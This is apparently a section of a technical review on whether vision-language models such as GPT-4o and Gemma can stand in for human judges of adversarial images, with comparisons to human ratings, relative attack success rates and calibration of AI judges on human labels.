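A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so researchers can ask it the same question they ask human annotators. Fazlija and colleagues turned their participants' instructions into a prompt for GPT-4o. They gave the model one image at a time, and it returned only a rating on the participants' scale from −2 to +2. It rated all 2,966 real photographs and all 6,924 attacked images.

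| Images | GPT-4o's average rating | Share with a negative rating | Gap from real photographs, GPT-4o | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.50 | 94.7% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| SemanticAdv | −0.91 | 89.1% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

GPT-4o caught roughly nine in ten images from four of the attacks, but it missed more than a third of ACA's and most of AdvPP's. If used to filter individual AdvPP images, it would let through many that people find suspicious.

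GPT-4o was better at judging an attack as a whole than the 29.5% suggests. It gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating, so it flagged AdvPP's images at least seven times as often as real ones. It also rated real photographs much higher than people did, at 1.81 on average. As a result, its gap between real and attacked images was larger than people's for every attack, including AdvPP. The rank correlation between the two columns of gaps is about 0.83. Comparing GPT-4o's average for each attack with its average for real photographs would have led to the correct conclusion that none of the six attacks comes close to looking unmodified.

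Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a rough first screen. That seems right, because it can reject an attack without human judges but can't confirm that one is good. If it found no gap for a new attack, researchers would still need people to find out whether the attack was good or GPT-4o had missed the gap.

Neither the prompt nor the participants' instructions included a question about what the image showed, so these results don't measure label preservation. Researchers train models to spot edits as a separate skill. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a vision-language model for recognising authentic pictures and for marking the altered region in edited ones. A model can do both perfectly without naming the object.

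Hu and colleagues ran a small test of the class question. They made pictures of vehicles to fool an older version of CLIP, then asked two vision-language models whether each picture showed a police car, ambulance, taxi or school bus. Among pictures whose unattacked version the model got right, the attack succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 in 22% of cases and against Qwen2.5-VL in 35%. The percentages suggest that there were only about 40 pictures. Still, the attack worked on both models even though it had used neither to make the pictures. If people still saw a police car in those pictures, either model, used as a judge, would have wrongly rejected a sizable share of them.

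Both are small models, and GPT-4o is two years old, so current models may do much better. SCOOTER's images and ratings are published, so the modification test is easy to repeat. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) used newer models as judges but did not test them against people. It had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 60 subtly altered images alongside three people, but it averages the six raters together, which would hide any difference between generous models and harsh people.

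### A judge inside the attack

Song, Go and Jung use a vision-language model in the attack itself. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack searches for ordinary editing instructions, such as a change of weather, that make a classifier fail. In each round, Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, writes one instruction for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for the object's material or colour. An image editor carries them out, and the attack submits the results to the classifier. It then refines the most damaging instruction and tries combining it with others, making at most 100 submissions per photograph.

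When an edited picture fools the classifier, Gemma also acts as the verifier. It sees the original and the edited picture side by side, with a description of the original and the instruction. It checks three things:

1. The picture is a plausible result of the instruction.
2. The main subject still fits the description.
3. Only the intended features have changed, such as the background, lighting or surface.

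If Gemma rejects the picture, it writes a sentence describing the main fault, and the search continues with that feedback. The attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs, depending on the classifier. Every success also required Gemma's approval, so these figures are a kind of joint success rate, with Gemma in place of human judges.

Gemma's usefulness as a verifier depends on how often it approves a ruined picture, meaning one that no longer shows the original object. Even a low error rate can let many through. Suppose 1,000 edited pictures fool the classifier, but only 200 still show the original object. A verifier that accepts 95% of the good pictures and 5% of the ruined ones will pass 190 good and 40 ruined, so 17% of the pictures it passes are ruined. That share rises if the attack ruins more pictures.

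Here the verifier's errors may also be hard to avoid, because the same model writes the instructions. If Gemma classifies a moss-covered teapot as still obviously a teapot, it may both propose that edit and approve the result. The feedback then steers later edits towards whatever Gemma accepts. Gemma is also given the original image, which may make it more likely to approve an edit. The paper's main text reports no human check of Gemma's verdicts, so the error rate is unknown.

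Song, Go and Jung did guard against one kind of false success. An instruction might name another ImageNet class, for example by asking for an ambulance behind the dog. The researchers call this prompt leakage and found it in 0.9% to 6.5% of instructions. If the classifier predicted the leaked class, they counted the attempt as a failure.

That rule catches only classes named in the instruction. An instruction to move the dog to a busy harbour names no ImageNet class, but the editor may well draw a container ship, which is one. To apply the no-rival criterion, someone would have to inspect the picture as well as the instruction.

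The verifier also appears to play no part in the paper's second experiment, which reused successful instructions on 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. Song, Go and Jung counted a result as a success if the classifier got it wrong, and the average success rate was between 41.8% and 43.8%, depending on the classifier originally attacked. These are ordinary attack success rates, since neither people nor software checked whether the images still showed the original object.

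### An unattacked twin for every image

Hu and colleagues avoid using a model to recognise the attacked image. They reject CLIP as a judge because using it would make their benchmark reliable only for images that don't fool CLIP. They also leave FID out of their main measures, partly because an attack might fool the network used to compute it.

Their attack makes pictures from text instructions, so there is no original photograph to compare with. They therefore require the generator to produce both an adversarial picture and a similar ordinary one, which they call an exemplar, for each instruction. In their own method, the generator makes the two together. It makes the exemplar with the usual steps for removing noise. For the adversarial picture, it also steers the result towards fooling the classifier, while limiting its distance from the exemplar.

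If the classifier labels the exemplar a canoe, it probably shows one, because classifiers are fairly dependable on ordinary pictures. The adversarial picture is very similar to the exemplar, so it presumably shows a canoe too. Hu and colleagues measure the similarity with LPIPS and with MS-SSIM, which compares local patterns at several scales. They argue that comparing two neighbouring pictures takes less high-level recognition than naming an object, so an attack has less to exploit.

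The relative attack success rate counts only pairs whose exemplar the classifier gets right. For K pairs, it is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{relative}} = \frac{\text{pairs with a correct exemplar and a successful attack}}{K \times \text{accuracy on the exemplars}}$$

The denominator of the relative rate is the number of exemplars the classifier gets right. Suppose there are 200 pairs and the classifier gets 150 exemplars right. The attack succeeds in 90 of those 150 pairs and in 45 of the other 50. The ordinary rate is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%, but the relative rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The relative rate excludes the other 45 successes because the classifier got those exemplars wrong, perhaps because the generator had drawn the object poorly.

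The exemplar is evidence about the attacked picture only if the two look alike. The formula doesn't check this, so a relative rate needs a similarity score beside it. The earlier table comparing five methods on ImageNet labels and coarser ones gives relative rates. On ImageNet labels, SD-NAE had a rate of 47.4%, but its LPIPS of 0.457 means its pictures were far from their exemplars. VENOM had a rate of 34.4% with an LPIPS of 0.023, so its successes are much better supported.

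The correction can also leave very few objects to count. Hu and colleagues report a relative rate of 92.2% for three-dimensional objects, but the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the unattacked objects. The 92.2% therefore describes about a fifth of what the generator made. People might have recognised many of the other objects, but the relative rate excludes them.

All of this assumes, as Hu and colleagues state, that the generator has no incentive to make exemplars that are themselves adversarial. Suppose a generator prompted for a dog draws two nearly identical zebras, and the classifier mistakes one of them for a dog. The misclassified zebra becomes the "correct" exemplar, and the correctly classified zebra becomes the successful attack. The pair gets the highest score for both success and similarity, even though nobody would see a dog in either image.

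An ordinary image generator is unlikely to do this by accident, and Hu and colleagues' method makes only one of the two pictures adversarial. The assumption would be much weaker if someone trained a generator to maximise the relative rate. A high similarity score also doesn't prove that an image still shows its original class, since changing about twenty well-chosen pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

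### Calibrating a judge on human labels

Software can still save work if people label a sample of the images that fooled the classifier and the researcher uses their labels to correct the software's pass rate. The people should judge what the pass rate is meant to measure, which is whether each image still shows its original class, without seeing the software's results.

Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 such images and rejects 200. People then label 100 randomly chosen images from each group. They accept 85 of the 100 that the judge accepted and 10 of the 100 that it rejected. The estimated pass rate is

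$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.70$$

so the judge's own figure of 80% was ten points too high. The sampling errors of the two groups combine to a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \sqrt{0.8^2 \times \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100} + 0.2^2 \times \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. If the same people had labelled 200 images at random, with no judge involved, the margin would have been 6.4 points. This judge has hardly helped.

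A more accurate software judge reduces the margin of error. If people accepted 98 of the 100 images the judge accepted and only 4 of the 100 it rejected, the estimated pass rate would be 79%, with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for random labelling. Random labelling would need nearly 1,200 human labels to reach the same margin.

The share of images on which the judge and people agree can mislead. If people accept 95% of all images, a useless judge that accepts everything will agree with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. It also matters whether the judge accepts what people reject or rejects what people accept. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared an AI judge with blind human labels on 300 answers to questions about images. They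 agreed on 99.0%, with a kappa of 0.98, and in all three disagreements the judge rejected an answer that the person accepted. However, this judge was given the correct answers, which made its task easier than deciding whether an adversarial image still shows its original class.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows how inaccurate an unchecked AI judge can be. It used two AI judges to measure how often a model answered a question as if the image supported the answer when it did not. For the model before extra training, the judge that could see the images put the rate at 44.8%, and the one that read only the text put it at 74.1%. To check the judges, two annotators labelled 420 responses without seeing the verdicts, and a third person settled their 99 disagreements. The rate based on the human labels was lower than either judge's. The sample deliberately included many cases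 where the judges disagreed, so the researchers had to weight the results, as in the calculation above.

The human labels have to come from humans. *VisInject* (2026) compares its AI judge with a "human" labeller that was Claude Opus 4.7. High agreement between them could mean both are right or both make the same mistakes.

A calibration holds only for the judge and the attack it was made with. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) used an AI judge to compare text descriptions of images on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted scores of at least 0.5 as successes. When it replaced Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-6.1 Terra, the new method's gain in average score stayed the same, but its gain in success rate changed. One judge was more lenient and already scored most pairs above 0.5, so the new method had fewer failures to turn into successes. Changing the attack also matters, since GPT-4o caught 95% of the modified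 pictures when calibrated on NCF's images but only 29% on AdvPP's.
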